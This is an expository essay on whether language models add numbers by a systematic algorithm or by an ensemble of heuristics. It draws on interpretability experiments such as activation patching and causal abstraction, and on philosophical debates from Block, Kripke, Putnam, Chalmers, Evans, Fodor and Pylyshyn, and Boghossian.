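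Besides coming from a short rule, the circuit must stay reasonably small as its inputs get longer. The rule "List every pair of numbers with its total" is short, but it generates a lookup table. For hundred-digit binary numbers, that table would have about 10⁶⁰ rows, and filling it in would already require a method of addition.

Some neural networks have similarly compact descriptions. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a single construction that does modular addition for inputs of every length if the neurons use a sine activation function. Standard neurons suit the task less well because the output of a network built from them must change slope more often as the inputs get longer.

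A compact description can also apply to neurons that a network learned by itself. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the feedforward block of a Pizza network, where each neuron has an input phase φ and an output phase of about 2φ. They showed that the neurons' contributions approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

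The integral runs over a full circle of phases, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve. Since k already includes the factor 2π/59, the result is two thirds of the Clock score.

Viewed alone, one of these neurons might seem to respond most strongly to an arbitrary set of numbers. The formula gives every neuron's role from its phase and weight. Yip and colleagues used it to bound the block's error across all inputs without running each one, and they found the same pattern in 150 other networks. This is much stronger evidence for a single method than labels for individual neurons would be.

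### Does Othello-GPT follow a short rule?

Responding to the 2024 findings about Othello-GPT, one reader argued that the heuristics might be a clean, uniform algorithm running in parallel if a short description could generate them. A normal program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and it is obvious only from the source code that they all come from the same few instructions.

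Such a description exists for legal moves, because the rule of the game fits in one sentence. Applying that rule to every square and direction gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. The total, 1,036, is the number of patterns the researchers looked for in the model.

Another participant pointed out that even a general rule would have to check all the squares in the same forward pass. We would therefore expect separate neurons for separate squares whether the model uses a general method or a collection of memorized patterns.

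This weakens the argument that many local detectors can't form an algorithm, but it doesn't show that Othello-GPT has one. The short description describes the game, and the model's neurons didn't match all the patterns. The rules for determining who owns each square are a harder case, because nobody has found a compact description of the whole set. The researchers also noted that the model still makes occasional illegal moves, which a simple Othello program would not.

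### Are heuristics all there is?

A more ambitious position is that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics, and that more powerful systems need only learn more of them and combine them better. A heuristic here is any simple, local and understandable function that is learned from data and whose output later layers can use. On this hypothesis, networks handle new problems by combining heuristics in new ways, and they may also use heuristics to plan or search.

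The findings on arithmetic and Othello make this idea attractive, since researchers found simple rules even in tasks with well-known algorithms. It also suggests a practical way to study models, by finding the simple functions active in one forward pass and working out how they fit together, without first listing every concept the model represents.

The main objection is that the hypothesis rules out very little, because enough simple functions can make up any computation. Its proponent accepts that it may explain too much, but replies that it makes the testable prediction that people will be able to understand the resulting descriptions. A critic answered that this doesn't follow, because a computer made of billions of logic gates isn't easy to understand even though each gate is. The critic proposed adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others.

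Even if the hypothesis is true, it isn't evidence against the ensemble executing an algorithm. Its definition of a heuristic is broad enough to include the gates of a carry-lookahead adder, which adds exactly. The hypothesis describes the individual heuristics but doesn't specify what they compute together.

### What nobody has shown for large models

To establish that an ensemble of rules in a large model is an exact algorithm, researchers would need to prove that the right answer outscores every rival on every input in the domain when all the rules act together. They would also need to show that a short rule generates these partial rules. Nobody has shown both for the rules found in large language models.

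He and colleagues could prove a joint guarantee because they knew the frequency, phase and strength of every neuron. Labels such as "result from 150 to 180" don't include how strongly a neuron supports each answer, so they aren't enough to prove that the right answer will win.

The heuristics also don't cover every case. Llama3-8B gets some additions wrong even in the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested, so the ensemble it actually runs isn't exact there.

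The waves found in language models come closest to a short generating rule. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for GPT-J's neurons accounts for only part of the model's performance, and it does not explain how the model combines the two numbers.

A model may also represent the inputs to a rule without representing its result. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a Llama model with one billion parameters after extra training on arithmetic. Simple classifiers were applied to the model's internal state just before the answer. They could identify the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and of the second 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected by chance.

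After additional training to improve the model's handling of numbers, the last digit of the sum became readable 84.8% of the time. The low figure before that training doesn't prove that the model lacked the digit, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form. But the Chinese remainder method needs the remainders of the sum, so finding the remainders of the two inputs doesn't by itself show that a model uses the method.

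## What would show that a system executes one algorithm and not another?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for deciding which algorithm a system runs. The weakest is based only on the system's answers. Stronger ones are based on its internal states, which abilities fail together, and the effects of changing an intermediate result.

### Giving the same answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line.

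The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. Block concludes that no pattern of behavior, actual or possible, is enough to make a system intelligent, because it also matters how the system processes information. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they talked as we do but had a very different psychology.

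Block's example proves that two systems can give the same output for every input and still work differently, but a real system could work like his machine only if the list fit in its memory. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, or more than ten billion for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model. If such a model could reliably add randomly chosen ten-digit numbers, it couldn't be looking up stored totals. So once we know how much a system can store, its answers can rule out a lookup table, but they don't rule out the other methods.

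Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the idea that language models approximate Block's machine. Part of their evidence is that some networks memorize their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start getting new ones right. The networks usually become simpler as this happens, which is hard to explain if they are only storing more examples.

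Saul Kripke raised a different problem in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus, but for 68 and 57, which she has never added, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asked what fact about her makes 125 the answer that agrees with what she meant by "plus" all along. Her past answers don't settle this, and he argued that her dispositions don't either, because they cover only finitely many sums and include dispositions to make mistakes. If her dispositions defined her rule, then whenever she tended to forget a carry, the wrong total would be correct by that rule.

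Block's machine produces the same outputs by a different method, whereas quus is a different function that matches addition on a limited set of cases. Researchers can check every case in a small range to rule out any departure from addition there. A model that correctly added every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 would be computing addition on that range, whatever it did with larger numbers.

The problem returns when Llama3-8B gets a few of these additions wrong. We could say that it adds and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it correctly computes a function that differs from addition on those pairs. For a pocket calculator, we can appeal to what its designers intended, but nobody designed Llama's neurons to add. Beckmann and Queloz cite the possible answer that training selects internal states for their effects, so a state can have a function and fail to perform it. Since training favored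 correct totals, this gives us a reason to call a wrong total an error, but it doesn't show which method produced it.

### Matching states to steps

A stricter standard requires the system's internal states to match the steps of the algorithm. Without further conditions, this standard is too easy to meet. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them).

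Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can group the states from the odd-numbered minutes as A and the rest as B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. We could label the rock's states in the same way so that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying.

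Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the mapping must also hold under circumstances that didn't occur. A system in a state that counts as A must move to one that counts as B, however it reached the first state. The rock fails this condition in two ways. If a cloud had passed over at the third minute, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. And if the automaton has another rule, such as "C leads to D", Putnam's labels don't specify which state of the rock counts as C, because they were assigned from a single run in which C never came up.

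Chalmers then shows that even this condition is too weak for automata that take no input. His example is an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, we label them C, D, E. Had someone set the dial to 2, the object would have gone through C, D and E. Although the clock only ticks, an object with enough dial positions meets the condition for every such automaton.

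He therefore turns to automata that take inputs and whose states have several parts, each matched to its own part of the physical system. For column addition, one part of the system would have to hold the current digit and another the carry, and both would have to change in the right way for any pair of numbers. An ordinary rock doesn't meet this condition, but a cash register can.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop objects to Chalmers's use of events that don't happen. On a fixed input and over a limited time, a system follows a single path, and Putnam's labels can match that path. Bishop is asking whether running a program could be enough to produce a mind, and it is puzzling how a branch the program never takes could affect that. His objection has much less force when the question is which algorithm a system executes, because an algorithm is a general procedure. A film of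 a child adding 36 and 59 shows every step, but we can't use it to add 36 and 60.

Language models take inputs, and activation patching can directly test Chalmers's condition on them by putting the model into a state it wouldn't otherwise have been in.

### What breaks together

Gareth Evans suggested a test that uses an invented language of ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald". Pairing them gives 100 sentences. A speaker could understand all 100 either through 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, or through 20 general ones, one for each name or predicate.

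Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the two kinds of evidence that Evans thought could show whether a speaker has a disposition for each word or for each sentence. The first is how she learns the language. Ten sentences are enough to introduce all 20 words, if each sentence has a new name and a new predicate. A speaker with a disposition for each word could then understand the other 90 sentences, while a speaker with a disposition for each sentence would still know only ten. The second is how she loses the ability. If she has a disposition for each word and an injury destroys her understanding of the name "John", she should lose all ten sentences about John at once. If she has 100 separate dispositions, there is no reason she would lose those ten together.

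Martin Davies developed a condition called causal systematicity. It requires that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single mechanism is involved in producing all of them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the condition to language models. In one of her examples, researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The edit also changes the model's answers to reworded questions, which would not happen if the model had memorized a separate answer to each question about the tower. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of a shared mechanism.

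Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his standard. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought the two phrases might set off different processes. Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar enough to engage the same mechanism. Claude's addition features support her reply, since the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is active both in a plain sum and in a journal citation.

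The same test can separate some methods of addition. Suppose we could remove one piece of each method and then try three sums:

| Method | Piece removed | 36 + 59 | 46 + 19 | 62 + 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The row for 36 + 59 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Last digit and estimate | The rule that 6 and 9 give a final 5 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Column addition | The entry 6 + 9 = 15 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

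If a system that adds column by column loses its entry for 6 + 9, it will fail on both 36 + 59, which uses that entry for the ones, and 62 + 91, which uses it for the tens. Losing a rule about last digits would affect only the first problem. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule from Llama3-8B, accuracy fell further on problems that fit the rule than on others. By Evans's test, this rules out a store of unconnected answers. But they didn't compare problems like 36 + 59 and 62 + 91, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons belong to a last-digit rule or to a table that the model reuses in every column.

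Even if the model still answered 62 + 91 correctly after the damage, it could be running an exact algorithm. A carry-lookahead adder, which works out its carries in parallel, has separate parts for separate columns, so damage to the units part would not affect the tens.

Evidence from damage may also be unreliable in general. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, recounts a counterexample by Davies. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells depend on nutrients that flow along the rows and columns. If one supply fails, she loses ten sentences together, just as if she had forgotten a word, even though she never had a general disposition for that word.

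Ablation is open to the same objection. Switching off a group of neurons might make the model get a family of sums wrong because the neurons keep its running state at the right scale for those sums, not because they encode a rule about them. Switching off random neurons for comparison doesn't fully rule this out, since most of them wouldn't have such a role either.

Davies's solution was to look at revision as well as loss. If someone changes what a state encodes, the outputs should change to match. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with the journal citation by replacing Claude's feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Cutting off a nutrient would explain a wrong year, but not why the new year ended in the digit that 9 + 9 requires.

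The blog post questions whether revision is safe from a similar counterexample. It may not be, but the counterexample would be harder to construct. The supply would have to vary so that it produced the right new answer for each of many sums, and it would then be carrying information about the sums.

Wright raises a different objection, that someone could accept all of Evans's evidence, keep the list of 100 separate meanings, and add that one physical state is involved in every sentence about John. Nothing in the evidence requires that state to be about John. Similarly, an ablation might show that many sums depend on a neuron without showing that the neuron represents a remainder. This objection matters more for deciding whether a model understands numbers than for identifying its algorithm, which is largely a question of what depends on what.

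Wright also notices that Evans counts 20 states for a theory that has 21 principles. The extra principle covers how a name and a predicate combine to make a sentence that is true or false, and no separate state corresponds to it. Similarly, the rules in a heuristic ensemble may have their own neurons, but no neuron adds up the points and chooses the highest total, because the model's architecture does that. A list of removable parts would leave out the step that turns partial rules into an answer.

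### Swapping an intermediate result

Causal abstraction makes the idea of revision precise. It maps a network to a simpler algorithm so that changing a variable in one has an effect that matches changing the corresponding variable in the other. Researchers test the mapping with interchange interventions, in which they patch the network's activations and check whether the results match the algorithm's predictions.

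Suppose a model correctly answers 2 + 3 + 4, and we suspect that it first adds 2 and 3 and then adds 4 to the subtotal. We have also found a part of the model that seems to hold the subtotal. We run the model on 10 + 20 + 5 and save that part's activity, which should stand for 30. Then we run it on 2 + 3 + 4 again and paste the saved activity in. If we are right, the model will answer 34, because it will add 4 to the borrowed subtotal. Other possibilities lead to other answers:

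| What the part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 25 = 27 |
| The first number only | 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 |
| The final total | 35 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |

None of the correct answers to the two original problems is 34, so the model can't reach it by copying either one. It has to combine part of one problem with part of the other. In general, the mapping holds if, for every pair of inputs,

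network's answer to input 1, with the part set as on input 2 = algorithm's answer to input 1, with the variable set as on input 2

Researchers usually try many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the model's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction. High accuracy for one algorithm isn't enough, because its rivals may do nearly as well. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, swaps based on a common scale of measurement did far better than chance. That result alone would have looked like strong support for a common scale, but swaps based on separate comparisons of numerals and units did better still.

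### When almost any algorithm fits

In a real network, the subtotal may be spread across thousands of neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore try to express the network's activity in new coordinates, a few of which hold the subtotal. They swap the values of those few coordinates and convert the result back into neuron activity. The conversion into new coordinates is called an alignment map, and researchers often train it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The map is usually linear, much like rotating the axes of a graph.

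Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs leave different internal states in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it.

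The three-number sum shows roughly how this could happen. Each problem puts the network in its own internal state, so a complex enough map can identify the problem from the state and label it with whatever subtotal the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can convert the new labels into a state that makes the network give the required answer. We could then appear to find that the network adds the last two numbers first, even if it actually starts with the first two. The algorithm would be in the map, with the network supplying little more than a distinct state for each problem.

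This is close to Putnam's argument about the rock, but here the mapping also predicts what happens under interventions. So Chalmers's requirement that a mapping support counterfactuals isn't enough without a limit on how contrived the mapping can be. Chalmers chose not to object that Putnam's groupings of states were unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural ones. Sutter and colleagues similarly know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

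They found the problem in practice too, using Pythia models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names by checking the order in which they appear. With a complex map, swaps gave the predicted answer almost every time even in untrained models, whose connections were still random and which couldn't do the task. With a linear map, swaps did so only in a fully trained model.

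Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn it from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. In another of their tasks, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy even with a complex map, probably because the map still wasn't powerful enough. However, they tested the maps on examples not used in training, so simple memorization can't explain the results for random networks. A tougher test would train the map on one kind of problem, such as sums below 100, and try it on another.

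One reply is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found as evidence that networks sometimes don't. This may be less of a problem for addition than it seems, because although it takes two directions in the model's activity to give a number's position on a dial, a linear map can pick out both.

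Another reply is to treat the complexity of the map as part of the evidence. As one Pythia model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became good enough. If an algorithm fits a trained network through a simple map but fits an untrained one only through a complicated map, there is much better reason to think it describes what the network learned. This doesn't give an exact cutoff, and researchers never settled the same argument about how powerful a classifier to use to read information from a network. But comparing the trained network with an untrained one is still far more informative than a single high score.

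Limiting the mapping between algorithm and network may still leave more than one algorithm that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests. The same algorithm could also match different parts of a network.

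One procedure for computing whether exactly one of A and B is true checks whether at least one is true and then whether both are. Another checks for A without B and for B without A. They give the same answer in all four cases but have different intermediate results. If a network can pass the tests for both procedures, passing doesn't show that it uses one and not the other.

Some of this variety is harmless. "Find the last digit of the sum" and "add the last digits on a dial of 10" can both be true of the same model, because the second is a more detailed version of the first. A redundant network may also run two methods side by side. It is more worrying when two accounts conflict over the same part and both fit every swap so far. Researchers then need a swap for which the accounts predict different results, as the two ways of grouping 2 + 3 + 4 predict 34 and 27.

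### A test for the ensemble itself

A heuristic ensemble can be one of the algorithms under test. Each rule becomes a variable, and the last step adds up the points. Suppose a model computes 226 − 68 = 158 with the same four rules as before: the answer is between 150 and 180, and it leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 3.

In another problem, 300 − 36 = 264, the range rule is "between 250 and 280". If we copy only the activity of the range neurons from this problem into the first, the ensemble should answer 278, the only number in that range that fits the other three rules. A model that worked out each digit separately would have no obvious reason to give this answer. Copying the hundreds digit from 264 into 158 gives 258, and copying the tens digit as well gives 268. An answer of 278 would therefore be evidence that the model uses this ensemble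 rather than a digit-by-digit method.

The experiments on Llama3-8B removed rules, changed single digits or copied large groups of neurons together, so they don't include this kind of swap. The swap would also test whether the rules work independently, because the prediction of 278 assumes that the remainder rules keep supporting the same numbers when the range changes.

The model's errors offer another test. If the ensemble account is right, the strengths of the rules should predict which sums the model gets wrong and which wrong number it gives. An exact algorithm would make no errors, so an account on which the model runs one needs something extra, such as noise in the carry, to explain them. Negative results are harder to use. For example, some attempts to control a model's carries have failed, but the model might store a carry in a form the researchers didn't consider.

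Swaps of this kind could give good evidence that a model uses a particular ensemble rather than column addition. They couldn't show whether the ensemble is exact, because that depends on every input in the domain, including untested ones. Kripke's example suggests that if the ensemble is right on most sums but not all, we could know every rule and weight and still disagree about whether the model is adding with some errors or correctly computing a different function.

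## Why does the classical view of reasoning require systematic rules?

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists would deny that a heuristic ensemble reasons, even if it gave the right total for every sum. On the classical view, reasoning means applying rules to structured symbols based on their form, regardless of what they are about. The most influential defense of this view is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to one another. Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that the success of transformers, which are networks of this general kind, has reopened the debate.

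### From "A and B" to "A"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". One is a network in which activating a node labeled "A and B" activates a node labeled "A". The other writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P.

When a classical machine has "A and B" written on its tape, "A" is part of that expression, and the machine copies that part. If a network instead uses a single node labeled "A and B", no part of the node means A. We could swap the labels on the nodes and the network would run exactly as before. Spreading each node over many neurons wouldn't add a part that means A, unless the pattern for "A and B" were built from the patterns for A and for B.

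The defining claims of the classical view are that thoughts are built from meaningful parts and that the processes leading from one thought to the next depend on how those parts are arranged. The rule that yields "A" from "A and B" therefore also yields "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that this structure must physically exist in the brain or machine and cause what happens next.

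Fodor and Pylyshyn object to systems whose steps ignore structure. They don't require a system to store its rules explicitly, and they allow it to carry out many operations at once, so running its checks in parallel doesn't disqualify a carry-lookahead adder. They also don't require every inference to be strictly valid, since a rule may preserve plausibility or "heuristic value" instead of truth. A heuristic could therefore be a classical rule if it worked on structured symbols.

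### Minds without gaps

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is an example of systematicity, which means that the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have structurally related ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never in this position. The classical explanation is that the two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts and the same rules combine them. If each thought had its own node, we would have no reason to expect someone who can think one to be able to think the other.

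Inference shows the same pattern, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call inferential coherence. People who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from a premise that lists three or four people. One could build a network that handled lists of one, three and five people but not two, four and six. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that no actual mind has gaps like these.

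The other classical argument is from productivity, the ability to produce and understand unlimited thoughts or sentences with finite means. Nobody understands infinitely many sentences, so the argument depends on separating competence, what a person is capable of, from performance, what the person does with limited memory, time and attention. People often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know more than their memory lets them use. Adding tape to a Turing machine gives it more memory without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself.

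The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland replied that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", so perhaps human competence isn't unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also puts clauses inside clauses, and nobody has trouble understanding it. Still, they base their argument on systematicity, which doesn't depend on any claim about unlimited capacities.

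Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies that language is systematic. We can say "John put his gear down" but not "John stowed his gear down", and "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear". One could defend systematicity by classifying "put" and "stow" as different kinds of verb, but if we divide verbs into new kinds every time a swap fails, the claim that words of the same kind are interchangeable can never be false.

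Johnson's examples are evidence against a strict law. They weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument less, because it requires only that abilities cluster far more than we would expect from a list. They weaken it even less in arithmetic, where we can replace any digit in the units column with any other and still have a sum.

### The implementation dilemma

A connectionist could specify that every network with a node for "John loves Mary" also has one for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this restates the fact without explaining it. They argue that some mechanism must ensure that the nodes occur in pairs, and the only one they know of is a system of structured symbols.

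They therefore argue that networks face a dilemma. A network without structured symbols doesn't explain systematicity, and one with them only implements a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, so it isn't a rival theory of the mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that one alternative, representing a thought as an unordered set of features, cannot distinguish some sentences with different meanings. "John loves Mary" would be the set {John as lover, loving, Mary as loved}. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would have the same set: John and Bill as the ones with the feelings, Mary and Sally as the objects of the feelings, loving, and hating. More specific features, such as "Mary as loved by John", would distinguish them, but then we would need about as many features as there are sentences.

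The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better alternative, in which a network combines the pattern for each part with a pattern for its role and adds the results. As a simplified example, let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and leave out the verb. The network stores the subject plus the object, and the subject minus the object:

| Thought | Subject plus object | Subject minus object |
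|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

Adding the two pairs in each row and halving the result gives the subject, which is John (1, 2) in the first row and Mary (3, 1) in the second. A network that can combine John and Mary in one order can also combine them in the other, even though no pair contains a separate symbol for either.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that "John" can't cause anything unless it is physically present as a separate part of the thought. This objection looks weaker now that researchers can test it with interchange interventions. If replacing John with Mary in the distributed representation of the subject changes everything that depends on the subject, that representation has the effects the classical view requires.

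Like Davies, Smolensky thought that a network represents a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in different contexts. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. A vague similarity isn't enough. "Furrier than" resembles "slower than" in some ways, but we can't infer anything about turtles and Ferraris by mixing the two. Smolensky's defenders therefore need to show that the variation is too small to affect the inference.

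A classicist could still say that a network of Smolensky's kind, if it works, merely implements a symbol system. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that many connectionists were trying to build structured representations all along, so this can't be the main point of disagreement. Implementing a symbol system would have been a defeat for connectionists who wanted a new theory of the mind, but the objection matters much less when the question is whether a network executes an algorithm. A network that implements a symbol system for addition does execute an algorithm for addition.

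### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical systems face the same problem as networks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names reversed. The machine builds its sentences from meaningful symbols, as the classical view requires, yet it can't represent Mary loving John.

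Letting the machine build sentences out of other sentences may guarantee that if it can write a sentence, it can also write its negation, and the negation of that, but not that it can swap the names in the sentence.

Aizawa compares this with a case from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the sun. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the center, could explain this only by adding an assumption that tied their motion to the sun's. In Copernicus's theory, it follows from the fact that both planets orbit closer to the sun than the earth does. Aizawa thinks that classicists and connectionists, like Ptolemy, both have to add an assumption, in their case about which symbols or connections a mind has.

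The best classical answer is that gaps in ability need explaining in a system with structured symbols, but not in a network with one node per thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a theory with structured symbols would have to "go out of its way" to allow for such gaps. Aizawa's machine needs a special restriction on the order of the names to produce gaps, whereas the network will have them unless something prevents them. This seems right, but it only claims that some abilities come more naturally to a system, not that they are guaranteed. The same kind of claim can hold for networks if training tends to give them parts that they reuse.

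### What this means for a sum

Column addition solves 36 + 59 using two facts, 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 = 8, and the rule for carrying. The same facts and rule give the answer to 63 + 95, where the columns are reversed, as 158. The two sums are related much as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are.

An ensemble might solve 36 + 59 with one heuristic for totals near 92 and another for a final 5. Neither helps with 63 + 95, which needs heuristics for totals near 158 and for a final 8. A model could have the first pair and lack the second, and adding up the points that heuristics give to each answer doesn't prevent this. The most precise form of the classical objection is that success on one sum doesn't guarantee success on a closely related one.

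A child who knows column addition can't necessarily do every similar sum. If the child never learned 7 + 9, they will fail on 37 + 59. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept gaps of this kind, since people can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". They expect only that people can recombine what they have learned.

If an ensemble does solve both sums, a classicist will call this an accident, because its training happened to reward both and other training might have produced one ability without the other. But "accident" is too strong if training reliably produces shared parts. Claude reuses its feature for adding a 6 to a 9, and one formula describes every neuron's role in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied. Such networks can solve related sums because the sums share parts of the network. Those parts are learned, though, so researchers have to look for them in each model.

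More test questions alone won't show whether a model has systematic representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) stress in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations, while most tests of networks measure only systematic behavior. A model could solve 36 + 59 and 63 + 95 with unrelated heuristics. It could also represent both sums in a structured way and still get one wrong because another component interferes.

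### Which kind of systematic thought?

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, argues that "the systematicity of thought" can mean four things:

- a pattern in what thinkers can do, such as being able to think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John
- the structure inside a single thought
- how well a whole body of thoughts fits together
- the ideal of making one's thoughts fit together better

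Queloz accepts that thinkers' abilities come in related groups and that thoughts have structure, but he denies that this shows people think in inner symbols. Following Evans, he suggests that someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability twice, the ability to think of something as happy. The structure of thought could then come from how people acquire and combine such abilities.

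This lets an ensemble be systematic without symbols, if its parts work like reusable abilities. A classicist can fairly ask why the abilities combine so dependably, because saying that a thinker has them doesn't explain it. Queloz proposes studying how people acquire them, which is a reasonable program but doesn't yet provide a mechanism.

A model can represent each problem in a perfectly structured way and still contradict itself, for example by outputting both 36 + 59 = 95 and 95 − 59 = 37. Queloz holds that coherence among thoughts comes in degrees, and that a system must at least tend to notice and correct contradictions before we can interpret its outputs as expressing beliefs. Such a tendency would show over many answers, so we can't find it by examining the contributions to one logit.

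### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Another classical requirement concerns the reasoner rather than the symbols. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks how inferring one belief from another differs from merely being caused to have it. In his example, a depressed man's thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes him to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

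According to Boghossian, the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Boghossian's Taking Condition is that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes the premises to support it and draws it for that reason. The condition helps explain why a mathematician should be troubled to hear that her inference isn't deductively valid, while a scientist needn't be. They take their premises to give different kinds of support. It also explains why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms imply the theorem, but she can't see them as supporting it without the proof.

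A sum of small contributions seems to fail this condition, because no neuron that raises the score for the answer 95 takes anything to support that answer. Boghossian says reasoning is something we do, not something done by "sub-personal bits of us".

But this objection applies to systematic rules as well as heuristics. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine doesn't take "A and B" to support "A" either, and a transformer that did flawless column addition would fail for the same reason. If a language model can meet the condition at all, the model as a whole must meet it, and Millière and Buckner note that this depends on the disputed question of whether models have beliefs.

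The condition could also make reasoning impossible. Suppose I believe that it rained last night and that the streets are wet if it rained, and I conclude that the streets are wet. Perhaps taking the premises to support the conclusion means also believing that if both premises are true, the streets are wet. If this belief is another premise, I need yet another belief to connect all three premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published this regress in 1895.

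Boghossian sees that the further belief would have to stay in the background. But a premise differs from a background belief because we base the conclusion on the premise, and basing is what the account was supposed to explain. He also worries that children may reason without having the concept of one belief supporting another. For example, Luke sees Drew's bicycle against a tree and thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may lack that concept.

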